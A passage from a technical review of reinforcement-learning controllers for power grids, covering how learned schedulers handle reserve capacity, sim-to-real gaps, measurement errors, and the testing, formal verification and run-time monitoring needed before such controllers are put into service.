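at each step, where R is the required reserve, r_g is the reserve on generator g, and C is a fixed price per missing megawatt. A policy can therefore have a perfect safety record while it is short of reserve in every hour. If a spare plant costs $2,000 an hour to keep running and provides 100 MW of reserve, the policy gains by running it only when C is above $20 per megawatt.

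The formula also differs from the NERC requirement in three ways:

- It adds up reserve on all generators, including the one that might fail. If a plant produces 400 MW and has 100 MW unused, that 100 MW disappears along with the plant.
- R is fixed, whereas the most severe loss depends on what each plant is producing.
- Ramp limits apply to hourly steps, so the sum includes capacity that a plant couldn't deliver within ten minutes.

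The results show that a policy can have zero safety cost and still perform far worse than the optimum. An exact solver's best schedule scored −197,258. Among the learned policies with zero safety cost, one trained with the FOCOPS algorithm scored −220,312, about 12% worse, and one trained with P3O scored −556,101, nearly three times the optimal cost. The difference could come from fuel, unmet demand or missing reserve, but the published totals don't separate them.

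A designer could move the shortfall from the reward to the safety cost and give it a budget of zero. Reserve would then formally be a constraint, but it would have the same weaknesses in training as any other constraint with a zero budget.

### A benchmark with no reserve requirement

The clearest evidence on how learned schedulers treat spare capacity comes from a benchmark that EPRI created for a competition on faster unit commitment. The task is to schedule 51 fuel-burning plants, representing the Irish system, hour by hour over 72 hours. *Learning to Fix* (Fritz, Makrides and colleagues, 2026), the winning entry, formulates the problem with a single system-wide constraint, that generation equals demand in each hour. The formulation includes no transmission lines and no reserve requirement.

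The competition therefore rewarded entries for removing spare capacity. *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry that finished fourth out of 123 teams. A neural network proposes a schedule, and a repair step then turns off the most expensive plants as long as the rest can still meet demand. Another step trims the hours in which a plant runs near its minimum output. Both steps make sense for this benchmark, but on a real grid those plants might have served as the reserve.

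*Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (Pramita and O'Sullivan, October 2026) is the first published reinforcement learning study on that benchmark. They left out hydropower and storage, gave every method a perfect forecast, and tested on 100 unseen cases. A case counts as feasible if the schedule leaves less than 1 MWh of demand unserved over three days.

They compared the learned policies with the best schedule an exact solver could find and with a simple merit-order rule. Each hour, the rule adds plants from cheapest to most expensive until their capacity exceeds, by a chosen margin, the demand left after subtracting wind and solar output. The table's second column gives fuel and start-up costs, and the third adds penalties, mainly $12,533 for each megawatt-hour of unserved demand.

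| Scheduler | Cost above optimum | With penalties | Cases feasible | Average plants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 0 | 0 | 100% | 12.9 |
| Rule, no margin | 1.6% | 24.3% | 19% | 12.7 |
| Rule, 5% margin | 2.8% | 14.1% | 52% | 13.3 |
| Rule, 10% margin | 4.1% | 11.1% | 58% | 13.8 |
| Rule, 20% margin | 7.1% | 10.1% | 66% | 15.1 |
| PPO from scratch, plain cost reward | 43–46% | 48–52% | about 90% | 28–29 |
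| PPO with imitation and careful fine-tuning | 2.6% | 5.2% | 71% | 14.8 |

The plants running in the optimal schedule could produce a median of only 1.03 times demand. At a demand of 3,000 MW, that leaves 90 MW spare, while the benchmark's medium-sized plants average almost 300 MW each. Losing almost any of them would cause a shortfall. The schedule is optimal only because the benchmark contains no failures or forecast errors.

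With this rule, the first 5% of margin raises the share of feasible cases by 33 percentage points and costs 1.2 points. The next 15% raises the share by only 14 points and costs 4.3. Even with a 20% margin, a third of the cases fail. The rule doesn't look ahead, so these cases probably fail because some of its capacity can't ramp up quickly enough when demand rises.

### Why the agents ran twice as many plants

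A cost-minimising schedule has almost no slack, so it is surprising that the agents trained from scratch ran about twice as many plants as the optimum, whichever algorithm, reward and settings Pramita and O'Sullivan tried. Even a reward with an extra penalty for capacity above 115% of demand didn't prevent this.

Their explanation is that the spare plants protect the agent from its own exploration. During training, PPO samples an on-or-off decision for each plant separately. If each of 13 needed plants has a 10% chance of randomly switching off, all 13 stay on only 25% of the time. When a 250 MW plant drops out for an hour and nothing can replace it, the penalty is about $3.1 million. Keeping a spare plant running typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour. At $2,000, it pays for itself if it prevents one such shortfall in about 1,600 hours, and a policy that randomly switches plants off needs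 it far more often.

They tested this in several ways. They took a lean policy, which had learned from the solver's schedules, and continued its training while flipping a share of its decisions at random. They then counted the plants it ran when acting without any noise, and calculated how many plants would have been best for the merit-order rule under the same noise:

| Decisions flipped in training | Plants the policy ran | Best number for the rule | Cost above optimum, with penalties |
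|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 14.7 | 4.5% |
| 2% | 17.2 | 16.9 | 13.2% |
| 5% | 17.0 | 18.0 | 17.3% |
| 10% | 17.8 | 22.4 | 33.2% |
| 20% | 19.1 | 27.8 | 62% |

Noise clearly enlarges the fleet. The increase was close to the prediction at low noise but well short of it at higher noise, perhaps because the cautious training settings limit how much the policy can change.

In another test, the agents trained from scratch and the merit-order rule both acted under comparable noise. All 12 agents did better than the rule, with costs 16% to 63% lower. So the agents had learned good schedules for conditions in which plants keep switching off at random.

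The explanation doesn't cover every result. One PPO variant finished training with little noise but still ran 26 to 27 plants, although the calculation predicted 18 to 19. Agents trained with DQN drifted towards running more plants even with almost no noise. The study suggests that DQN's separate estimates for each plant favour whichever choice is safest regardless of the other plants, but doesn't test this.

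### Closing the gap to the optimum

The best results came from reducing the need to explore. Pramita and O'Sullivan first trained a policy to copy the exact solver's schedules. On its own, this policy produced schedules that cost slightly less than the optimum, but only because they served 98.6% of demand, and none of them was feasible.

They then continued training with reinforcement learning, using small steps and no exploration bonus. The policy added one or two plants and came within 2.6% of the optimal cost. When they instead used standard settings on a policy that had copied the merit-order rule, its fleet grew from about 14 plants to 23, and its cost rose to 31% above the optimum.

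The careful version still has more slack than the optimum, with capacity of about 1.16 times demand, but it left 20 to 31 MWh unserved per case, mostly because it started plants at the wrong time. The agents trained from scratch, with twice the optimal fleet, still failed in about a tenth of cases at best.

### Accidental slack

Suppose an operator tested one of the over-committed agents and found that it always held ample reserve. It would still do so after the operator switched off random sampling, because the study measured the fleets with sampling off. This behaviour is part of the trained policy, but it comes from noise in training and not from any rule about reserve, so it may not persist if the agent is retrained with less noise. On this benchmark, such an update would cut the fleet from about 28 plants to 15 and look like a pure improvement.

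Spare plants may be worth more on a real grid than the benchmark suggests. Pramita and O'Sullivan note that some of them would act as reserve if forecasts were uncertain, though they didn't test this. Spare plants would also be valuable if plants could fail. If each of 13 plants fails once in 2,000 hours, one fails about every 154 hours. At $3.1 million per failure, running without a spare costs about $20,000 an hour on average, ten times the hourly cost of a spare plant. Training in a simulator with realistic failures could therefore lead a policy to hold reserve without an explicit requirement.

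The policy would still weigh reserve against cost, whereas the NERC standard requires enough reserve to cover the largest loss, however unlikely. Random exploration also differs from real failures because it can switch off several plants at once and affects all plants alike.

A reserve requirement is one of the easier reliability rules to impose exactly, because it takes a few linear conditions in the solver's problem. The learned policy can then speed up the solver instead of replacing it. Pramita and O'Sullivan used their best policy to rule out plants that it predicted with high confidence should stay off, and the solver chose among the rest. This was 3.8 to 8.5 times faster than the solver alone, and the schedules cost on average 0.10% to 0.25% more than the best ones found. Fritz and colleagues used a similar approach on the full benchmark, including hydropower and storage. Their method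 was about 20 times faster on average, with a cost gap of 0.48%, and 99.81% of its schedules were feasible.

Neither of these solvers had a reserve requirement. The policy learned from schedules that held almost no reserve, and at its most aggressive setting it ruled out about two thirds of all plant-hours. If a reserve requirement were added afterwards, some of the excluded plants could be needed to meet it, and the solver would then produce a more expensive schedule or find no solution at all. The designer would need to train the policy on schedules that already meet the requirement.

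## Does constraint satisfaction in training carry over to deployment?

The over-committed agents in the unit commitment study held plenty of reserve, but only because of noise in their training. Every limit that a policy learns to respect raises the same doubt, since training happens in a simulator that only approximates the grid. To conclude that a policy which met its limits in training will meet them in service, an operator needs five premises:

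1. The simulator's physics, line ratings and delays match those of the real grid.
2. Deployment brings the same mix of demand, weather, topologies and outages as training.
3. The controller doesn't itself move the grid to unfamiliar operating points.
4. The listed constraints cover what can go wrong.
5. The policy runs in service as it did in training, with the same shield, noise and fallback.

Su and colleagues warn that constraints that hold in theory may fail in deployment because models differ from real systems, the algorithms have flaws, and wind, solar and demand are uncertain.

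### Errors in the simulator

*Physical AI*, a 2026 survey of robotics, distinguishes simulator errors caused by wrong parameters from those caused by missing mechanisms. Grid simulators can have both.

Wrong parameters are enough to break N-1 security. The three-line corridor can securely carry 200 MW, because any two of its lines can take 100 MW each. Suppose the impedance of one line is really 10% lower than in the simulator, so that it attracts more of the flow. If one of the other lines trips, it carries

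(1 ÷ 0.9) / (1 ÷ 0.9 + 1) = 52.6%

of the total, or 105 MW. The secure flow is therefore 190 MW. A policy that learned to run the corridor at 200 MW would violate the N-1 criterion at every step, and its training record would show no violations.

Delays have a similar effect. In an earlier example, demand in the city rose by 10 MW a minute for ten minutes while nearby plants could add only 5 MW a minute, so the flow on the corridor had to start at 150 MW to stay within 200 MW. If the plants respond three minutes late, the flow rises by 30 MW before they start and by another 35 MW afterwards, reaching 215 MW.

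A mechanism missing from the simulator is harder to fix, because no choice of parameters reproduces it. Grid2Op's developer guide *Creating a new backend* states that only steady-state power flow solvers were available as of December 2020. A policy trained with one of those solvers never encounters an oscillation or a fall in frequency.

Learned controllers can lose almost all their performance when moved from simulation to a real system. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested agents on a low-cost platform for connected devices. An agent trained in simulation got a normalised score of about 11.6 in simulation but less than 0.03 on the real system, where an agent trained directly on that system got about 0.49. The gap for line flows is probably much smaller, because engineers know the equations and measure many of the parameters. But Su and colleagues found that safe reinforcement learning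 studies rarely use a real environment, and that those that do mostly involve low-risk tasks such as managing a building's energy use, so there is little evidence of how large the gap is for a transmission grid.

### What Grid2Op's forecast function uses

Most shields for switching actions use Grid2Op's `simulate` function to predict an action's effects. If that function uses the same model as the environment, its predictions will be more accurate than they would be on a real grid.

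By default, Grid2Op's forecasts use a copy of the environment's solver, including its grid. The source code first checks whether the user has chosen a different solver for forecasts, then whether the environment comes with a separate grid file for them, and makes the copy only if it finds neither. The forecasts also take their thermal limits from the environment.

The predictions are still imperfect. According to Grid2Op's *Observation* documentation page, forecast demand and generation differ from the actual values that follow. The solver also starts from a different initial guess, which can change the result on larger grids. Ramp limits can differ too. If a generator can increase its output by 5 MW per step and its schedule already raises it by 2 MW, the environment applies only 3 MW of a 5 MW redispatch order. If an agent simulates the same order on the resulting state, the simulation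 applies the full 5 MW.

A shield tested with the default settings faces errors in the forecast but none in line impedances or ratings, so the test probably makes it look better than it is. The documentation notes that the forecast may use a different solver from the environment, because no model captures all of reality. A researcher could test a shield more severely by giving the forecast grid impedances that are wrong by a few percent and by changing the forecast's thermal limits with a function in the code. The forecast environment also removes the opponent, so a shield that uses it to plan several steps ahead does not account for attacks on lines.

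### Wrong measurements

A controller also needs accurate information about the present state. The standard observation in Grid2Op is exact, although the platform includes a noisy version.

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) compared two learned agents with a conventional controller that planned ahead using a DC power flow. All three performed about equally well with accurate data and tolerated random measurement errors to some degree. The learned agents coped badly with errors chosen to mislead them, a weakness that a test with random noise would have missed. Changing the measurements by 5% overall could push the agents' actions far from normal, and line flows and voltages often went outside their limits.

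Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose a fuller test for congestion-management agents. They alter only what the agent observes, so any loss of performance comes from its response to false data. The errors come from three sources:

- **Random faults.** One reading at a time either drops to zero, with a 20% chance, or changes by a random factor. Each fault lasts about half an hour on average.
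- **Targeted errors at every step.** An algorithm estimates which small changes would make the agent's best action look least attractive to it.
- **Targeted errors at chosen moments.** A second learned agent decides when an error would do the most damage.

The algorithm changes each reading by at most 10%. The second agent can use a similar technique under the same cap, or it can replace readings with zero or a very large number. Tjhay and colleagues cite an earlier study finding that state estimation, the calculation operators use to detect bad measurements, can't detect changes of up to 10%. Their metrics include how often the agent changes its decision, how long the grid survives and how much reward each action earns. The reward per action shows when an agent keeps the grid running but takes many unnecessary actions.

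A shield doesn't remove this weakness if it uses the same data as the policy. If an action would load a line to 104% but errors in the data make the shield underestimate loading by 10%, the shield predicts 93.6% and accepts the action. To rule out overloads despite underestimates of up to 10%, its threshold would have to be 90%.

### Conditions that training did not contain

Distribution shift is a change in how often a controller meets each kind of situation. It affects policies trained under a budget even if the simulator is perfect. Kushwaha and colleagues show that the expected cost in a CMDP can be written as

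J_C = Σ x(s, a) × c(s, a)

where x(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted, and c(s, a) is the cost of doing so. The weights x depend on the grid and the weather as well as on the policy.

Suppose a policy overloads a line in 5% of steps when the wind is extreme and never otherwise. If extreme wind makes up 1% of the training data, the policy causes 8,640 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 4.3 overloads in a month of 8,640 steps, within a budget of five. In a year when extreme wind makes up 3% of steps, the same policy causes about 13 a month.

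The formula also implies that if no situation becomes more than κ times as frequent, the cost can't rise by more than a factor of κ, which is 3 in this example. A policy with a true cost of zero therefore still has zero cost when familiar situations become more or less common. But no finite κ exists for a situation that never occurred in training, so this bound doesn't cover new situations.

Tests on "unseen" data often use conditions that differ little from training. Dogoulis and Cordy evaluated their controller on three grids, but for each one the test episodes were five unseen weeks on the same grid used in training. If a dangerous combination of weather and maintenance occurs in one week a year, five random weeks will miss it 91% of the time.

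Moving a controller to another grid is a stronger test. Malik's agents passed it, but so did the unprotected version. Dogoulis and Cordy report that the specialised competition agent, which did best on their 118-substation grid, can't run on other grids until someone regenerates its list of actions, which takes a huge amount of computation. An operator that adds lines or rebuilds a substation would face a smaller version of this problem.

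*Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* deliberately used unusual outages, removing two or three components at once, and compared the agent with a grid that had no controller. Its main measure was whether the grid avoided a complete blackout, which gives little information about how many limits the agent broke.

### Shift that the controller causes

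A controller also changes which operating points the grid visits, even if weather and demand follow the same pattern as before.

The effect is easiest to see for a policy that copies an expert. Suppose it makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps while the grid is in states the expert would visit. Over one day, or 288 steps, that is 0.3 mistakes on average. But one mistake can lead to a state the expert never visited, where the policy has learned nothing useful. If it then gets every later step wrong, the average rises to about 38 bad steps over one day and 138 over two. *Physical AI* cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that the performance gap between the policy and the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps.

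That is a worst case, because a grid can return to familiar conditions when demand falls at night or when a rule restores substations to their original layout. Such a rule raised PPO's survival on all the larger grids in RL2Grid, although this may be because the original layout is more robust rather than more familiar.

Reinforcement learning in a simulator reduces distribution shift, because the policy trains on the states its own mistakes lead to. The shift is more serious for parts of the controller that were fixed beforehand. Dogoulis and Cordy's method freezes its overload predictor before the policy starts training. If the policy takes the grid to states that are rare in the predictor's training data, the predictor's errors there may be much larger than average.

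Historical records have the same weakness. Recorded generation already reflects the redispatch that staff ordered, and operators who keep the grid N-1 secure produce few records of it near its post-outage limits, where a cost-minimising controller would run much of the time. Manoharan's linear screen was accurate on a lightly stressed grid but no better than chance on a heavily stressed one, and a margin calibrated on historical data can fail for similar reasons (see the next section).

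### Limits missing from the list

A policy can satisfy every constraint and still leave the grid unsafe. *Physical AI* calls this an objective gap. In its example, a simulation counts a robot's insertion of a part as a success because the depth is right, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

A designer could test for line outages with the sample code in Grid2Op's *Simulator*, a documentation page for a separate planning tool. The code removes each line in turn and reports a failure if another line is overloaded or the solver finds no solution. This check is reasonable, but it doesn't cover generator outages or voltage limits. The tool also ignores cooldowns and never disconnects overloaded lines, so it can't show whether an overload would start a cascade or whether the controller could still act in time. The page suggests a dedicated security analysis tool.

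The Iberian blackout, in which lightly loaded lines helped to raise the voltage, shows how much damage a missing limit can do. More varied training wouldn't make up for the missing limit, because a policy learns to avoid an outcome only if the simulator can produce it and the reward or cost reflects it.

### Changes between training and service

Malik trained policies without a shield, so that training could focus on long-term strategy, and added the shield afterwards. In the stress test, the shield blocked about 15% of the policy's decisions. A policy trained without a shield has had no training on a grid where so many of its actions are blocked.

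Removing a shield can be worse, especially if the policy was trained with an action mask. Even Malik's policy, which was trained without a shield, lasted only about four hours on its own after a forced outage. If a software fault disabled the shield, the operator would have to rely on that policy alone.

Retraining with less exploration noise can also change how much reserve a policy keeps. Limits on simulations or time can shorten the shield's check. Grid2Op can restrict how many simulations an agent runs per step and per episode, and control rooms have deadlines. If the shield tested 100 candidates in training but has time for only 20 in service, it will use its fallback more often, and the grid will reach different states.

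### Training for a range of grids

Domain randomisation trains the policy on many versions of the simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey of learned controllers for mobile networks, writes the objective as

maximise E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

where ξ stands for the uncertain parameters, such as line impedances, and J_ξ(π) is the policy's total reward in the simulator with those parameters. Because this is an average, good results on most versions can hide violations on a few.

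Robust training optimises for the worst version in a chosen set. Kushwaha and colleagues point out that robust reinforcement learning deals with uncertainty, while safe reinforcement learning deals with explicit constraints. A robust grid controller needs both, so its cost must stay within budget for every version ξ in the set. Chance-constrained training requires the cost to stay within budget with a chosen probability.

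To compare the drawbacks of each choice in the corridor example, suppose the impedances of the two lines that remain after an outage have independent errors, each uniformly distributed within ±10%.

| Requirement after the outage | Highest permitted flow |
|---|---|
| Average flow on each line is within its limit | 200 MW |
| Both lines are within their limits with 95% probability | 186 MW |
| Both lines are within their limits for every possible error | 182 MW |

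At 200 MW, one of the two lines is overloaded unless their impedances are equal. The designer should therefore constrain how often violations occur rather than the average loading. An impedance error doesn't change from one step to the next, so the 95% figure means that about one corridor in 20 would be insecure all the time.

Su and colleagues regard chance-constrained methods as underexplored in power systems. Robust training is more common there. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an early form of robust training for topology control. It trains an adversary that needs no access to the agent's internal workings, then trains the agent against it. The agent learns to resist only the disturbances that its adversary can produce. It can also learn to exploit the adversary's rules, as the 2026 competition entry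 did when it kept lines disconnected to prevent attacks.

### Updating after deployment

A designer can measure the real grid instead of preparing for every possible one. *Sim2Signal* (Lavoe, Yao and Mohanty, 2026) offers the broadest comparison of the two approaches, using traffic lights. It tests 18 remedies with two controllers in 33 settings, each with one kind of mismatch between simulator and reality, on road networks from five real locations. The most effective remedies generally estimated what had changed, while those that tried to make the policy insensitive to change did less well. Except when the mismatch was in how actions were carried out, a remedy that helped in one case could fail in another.

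*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes how particle accelerators drift with temperature, radiation damage and mechanical settling while the simulator stays the same. Engineers can fit the simulator to new measurements, which take time to collect, or fine-tune the policy on a small number of real transitions. Fitting the simulator may also work for grids, where operators already measure many line flows and could use them to correct the impedances in their model.

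Fine-tuning the policy is riskier on a grid. Operators can't let it explore overloads on a live network, so the real data would contain few examples near the limits. Each update also changes the policy, so earlier test results no longer apply. Correcting the model avoids both problems and immediately improves any shield that uses it.

### Guarantees from training and guarantees from a run-time model

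A policy that met its constraint budget in training did so on average over the situations it was trained on. A power flow check at run time tests each proposed action using the current measurements and grid model, so its guarantee depends on those inputs rather than on how often similar situations occurred in training.

| What goes wrong | Trained policy alone | Learned predictor as the check | Power flow check at run time |
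|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator has wrong parameters | No guarantee | No guarantee | Holds if the run-time model is correct |
| Demand, weather or topology is unfamiliar | No guarantee | No guarantee | Holds for the step it checks |
| The controller causes unfamiliar states | Partly covered by training in simulation | No guarantee if the data came from another controller | Holds for the step it checks |
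| A limit is missing from the list | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| The shield or fallback changes | No guarantee | No guarantee | Holds only if the check still runs and its fallback is safe |

Malik is right in principle that a shield enforces limits regardless of the training distribution, but the experiments contradicted the stronger claim that no violation occurs. The shield depends on an accurate model and on the existence of a safe action. With Grid2Op's default settings, the model in Malik's tests would have had no errors.

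The check can allow for some error. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* suggests simulating each candidate action with all demand and generation scaled up in steps from 0% to 10%, and choosing the action that keeps every line within its limits through the most steps. This form of robust control takes little compute, but it tests only one direction of forecast error because it raises everything together. More wind than forecast in the north and less in the south could overload a line that passes the test. The guide also suggests simulating each action with several lines disconnected in turn, and choosing the one that withstands the most outages.

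Combining the two tests multiplies the computation. On Manoharan's 300-bus grid, ten demand levels and 268 outages require 2,680 power flows for each action, which take about 32 seconds on one processor core. A controller that acts every five minutes could check nine candidate actions on that core.

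## How an operator can check that a learned controller keeps the grid secure

The power flow check in the previous section tests one action at a time. An operator deciding whether to put a learned controller into service also needs evidence about situations that haven't come up yet. Four kinds of checks can provide this evidence, and passing each one means something different.

| Check | What a pass proves | Cost |
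|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | No listed outage breaks a limit at this operating point | One AC power flow per outage, for every action |
| Statistical | Violations are rarer than a chosen rate, with a chosen confidence | One exhaustive check per sample, and more samples for a stricter rate |
| Formal | The neural network's output stays within a bound for every input in a region | Seconds to hours per property, and the calculation may not finish |
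| Run-time monitor | A backup controller can take over before the grid breaks a limit | Little at each step, but engineers usually have to prove first that the backup is safe |

### Solving every outage

An exhaustive check solves a full AC power flow for every outage on the contingency list each time the controller proposes an action. The result can be wrong if the grid model or the measurements are inaccurate or the list is incomplete, and the check would miss a fast cascade like the one in Spain.

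The check takes about 3.2 seconds per action on the 300-bus grid, which is slow when a controller compares many candidates. It is much more practical as a test before deployment, when an operator can check every operating point that a controller visits in a simulated year. At five-minute steps, a year has 105,120 operating points, or about 28 million power flows, which would take one processor core 94 hours. On the 2,869-node grid that Hunkemöller and colleagues used, the same test would take 80 cores about 14 hours.

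The tester needs a rule for outages where the solver finds no solution, which were about 5% of outages on the 300-bus grid. Manoharan treats these outages as splitting the network and leaves them out of the thermal check. But a solver can also fail because the grid is close to voltage collapse. A safer rule is to test separately whether the outage splits the network, and to count every other failure as a violation.

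### Counting clean samples

Suppose a tester picks n operating points at random from those the controller produces and runs an exhaustive check on each. If a share p of all its operating points were insecure, the chance that every sample came out clean would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a share of α or more, the tester needs this chance to be at most δ, the accepted risk of a wrong conclusion:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

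With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the required number of samples is 2.303 / 0.0513 = 44.9, rounded up to 45. If all 45 sampled operating points are secure, the operator has 90% confidence that fewer than 5% of operating points are insecure.

| Rate to rule out | Clean samples for 90% confidence | Clean samples for 99% confidence | Insecure steps a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 5,256 |
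| 1% | 230 | 459 | 1,051 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 | 105 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 46,050 | 11 |

Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% doubles the testing required, and each tenfold cut in the allowed violation rate multiplies it by ten. Even at the rate in the last row, the grid could spend almost an hour a year in a state where one outage could overload it.

The formula applies only when no sample fails. If the tester allows one failure, the required number of samples rises from 45 to 77, or from 23,025 to about 38,900. The tester has to set the number of allowed failures in advance, because anyone who keeps adding samples until the result looks acceptable will eventually pass a bad controller. A developer who retrains the policy after a failure also needs fresh samples, since the new version may have learned to handle the old ones.

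The samples must also be independent. Five-minute steps produce 23,025 operating points in 80 days, but neighbouring steps are nearly identical, and a spell of unusual weather can affect thousands of them. Collecting the same number at one step per day would require 63 years of data. In practice, an operator would have to simulate those years, so the result would depend on how realistic the simulated weather and demand are.

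A low violation rate doesn't limit how severe the remaining violations are. *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025) compares random sampling with a search for the worst case. Its neural network chooses which lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire, and an optimiser then redispatches generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible. The search looks for the demand, within 25% of normal, and the fire risk of each line that together leave the most demand unserved after redispatch. The team replaced the AC equations with a simpler approximation, which let them solve the search and the redispatch as one problem in about 1 to 31 seconds.

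They tested four neural networks on each of three grids, with 14, 24 and 118 buses. In all 12 cases, the search found more lost demand than the worst of 100 random samples, from 15% more to 3.6 times as much. By the formula above, 100 samples give 90% confidence that less than 2.3% of inputs are worse than the worst one sampled, and the search found inputs in that small fraction.

On the 14-bus grid, the search pushed most active power demand to its upper limit and most reactive power demand to its lower limit. An engineer might not have thought to test those cases, because low reactive demand normally makes shortages less likely. Chevalier and colleagues attribute the result to the neural network switching off more lines when reactive demand was low.

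### Proving bounds on a neural network

A search like this can find a bad case but can't prove that no worse one exists. Formal verification can prove this for a whole region of inputs by reasoning about the neural network's equations.

Most of the networks in this research consist of units that compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Take a policy with one input x, the demand on a scale from 0 to 1, and two units:

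a = max(0, x − 0.4) and b = max(0, x − 0.6)

The policy raises a generator's output by 100a − 100b megawatts, and the generator can ramp by at most 30 MW per step. A verifier could proceed as follows:

1. Bound each unit separately. Unit a is at most 0.6 and unit b is at least 0, so the output is at most 60 MW. This is true but too loose to prove the limit.
2. Split the range of x at 0.6, where unit b switches on.
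3. Below 0.6, a is at most 0.2 and b is 0, so the output is at most 20 MW.
4. Above 0.6, both units are on and x cancels out, so the output is exactly 20 MW.

The limit therefore holds for every possible demand, including those nobody sampled. However, each unit may need to be split into two cases, so a network with 150 units has up to 2¹⁵⁰ combinations. Solvers can discard most of them in groups, but the solving time still grows quickly with network size.

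Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, introduced this kind of proof to power systems. Their neural networks classify operating points as secure or insecure, mostly by the N-1 criterion, on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses. On the 9-bus grid, they used a verifier to find the most wind power the classifier would accept as secure. The true limit was 92.5% of the wind farm's capacity. The verifier first returned 97.4%, but at an impossible operating point where generation didn't match demand. When they added the power balance as a constraint, the result was 90.3%.

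Setting 80% of the network's weights to zero also cut the time to solve one proof question by a factor of 150 to 500, while accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.8%. But the proofs cover only the network's classifications, and about 2% of those were wrong on the test data.

Later studies verified neural networks that choose how much each generator produces. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated worst-case violations on grids of up to 300 buses. These were up to ten times larger than the worst found by conventional testing. The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range used in training, so training on a wider range than the network will meet in service reduces the violations.

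The AC equations have proved harder. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) describes an earlier method for AC optimal power flow that needed up to five hours on small systems.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) settle for upper bounds on the violations and use them during training. At each update, the algorithm penalises a quickly calculated bound on the worst violation anywhere in the input region. After training, a slower verifier tightens the bounds by splitting the region. The results are for a network that predicts the voltages of the cheapest dispatch on a 793-bus grid. In per-unit terms, 1 is the nominal voltage, or usually 100 MW for power.

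| Violation | Worst in 5,000 tests | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, bounds used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Generator output | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The tests in the second column used the network trained with the bounds. The improvement is large, but an operator still couldn't accept the result, because the true worst voltage violation lies between 0.05 and 0.35, and grids normally have to keep voltage within about 0.1 of nominal.

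The bounds also apply to the voltages that the network predicts, which may not match those on the real grid. On the 793-bus system, the active power demand implied by the predicted voltages was off by about 15% on average at individual buses. Giraud and colleagues also tried a network that sets the generators and leaves a power flow solver to calculate the voltages. That keeps the physics right, but the solver is iterative, and their method can't compute bounds through it. A reinforcement learning controller has the same problem, because it sends commands and the grid determines the resulting flows. Su and colleagues similarly point out that limiting a policy's actions is easy but keeping the resulting state within limits is hard.

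None of these studies verified a reinforcement learning policy or proved that a controller's decisions are N-1 secure. Giraud and colleagues' limits cover only the base case, and each outage would add another full set of limits to prove.

The verifier can also be wrong. Duong, in a presentation on checking such proofs, notes that verifiers have more than 20,000 lines of code and that researchers have repeatedly found bugs that made one declare an unsafe network safe. Verifiers can show the input that causes a violation, but they often provide nothing to check when they find no violation. An operator should therefore ask for a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

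### Handing over to a proven controller

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which covers machines controlled by learned software, concludes that realistic systems still cannot be completely verified and recommends adding a safeguard that works while the system runs. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor watches an unproven controller and switches to a backup when a violation is imminent (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Unlike a shield, which corrects single actions and leaves the policy in charge, the backup takes over completely.

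Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, built such a system for a solar inverter in a simulated microgrid with up to three power sources. A policy trained with reinforcement learning controls the inverter's voltage, which must stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup is a droop controller, a standard rule that adjusts the inverter's voltage and frequency in proportion to its power output.

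The team first calculated a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is positive only where the backup can keep the voltage within its limits from then on. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the monitor does the following:

1. It predicts the value of h one step ahead if the policy's command goes through.
2. It subtracts the largest error that the prediction could contain.
3. It hands control to the backup if the result is zero or less, or if the state is so close to the edge of its allowed range that it could leave within one step.

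The policy regains control once h is large enough that another handover is unlikely for several steps. This stops the system from switching rapidly back and forth.

To test the monitor, Damare and colleagues replaced the policy with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the monitor switched to the backup controller at 492.1 volts on average, about three steps before the 494.4-volt limit, so it left most of the permitted range usable. The trained policy never triggered a handover in the performance tests. With only the solar source connected, it settled the voltage in 67.5 milliseconds on average, versus 102.3 for the backup. When the team altered the policy's inputs to provoke unsafe commands, the attack succeeded at most 0.008% of the time, and the monitor switched in time.

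This is good evidence for the design, but it covers only one voltage limit in ten-second runs. A transmission grid would need a backup that can keep thousands of flows and voltages within limits after any listed outage, and none of the controllers described so far comes with a backup proven to do this. The obvious backup is the control-room staff, but they need far more than three steps' warning.

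In the earlier corridor example, city demand rose faster than local plants could follow, so the flow had to start at 150 MW to stay within 200 MW. If the staff needed five minutes to assess the situation before acting, it would have to start at 125 MW. If the monitor transferred control to the staff only when the flow neared 200 MW, they couldn't keep it within the limit. They might also take over a grid in an unusual topology that they had never operated.

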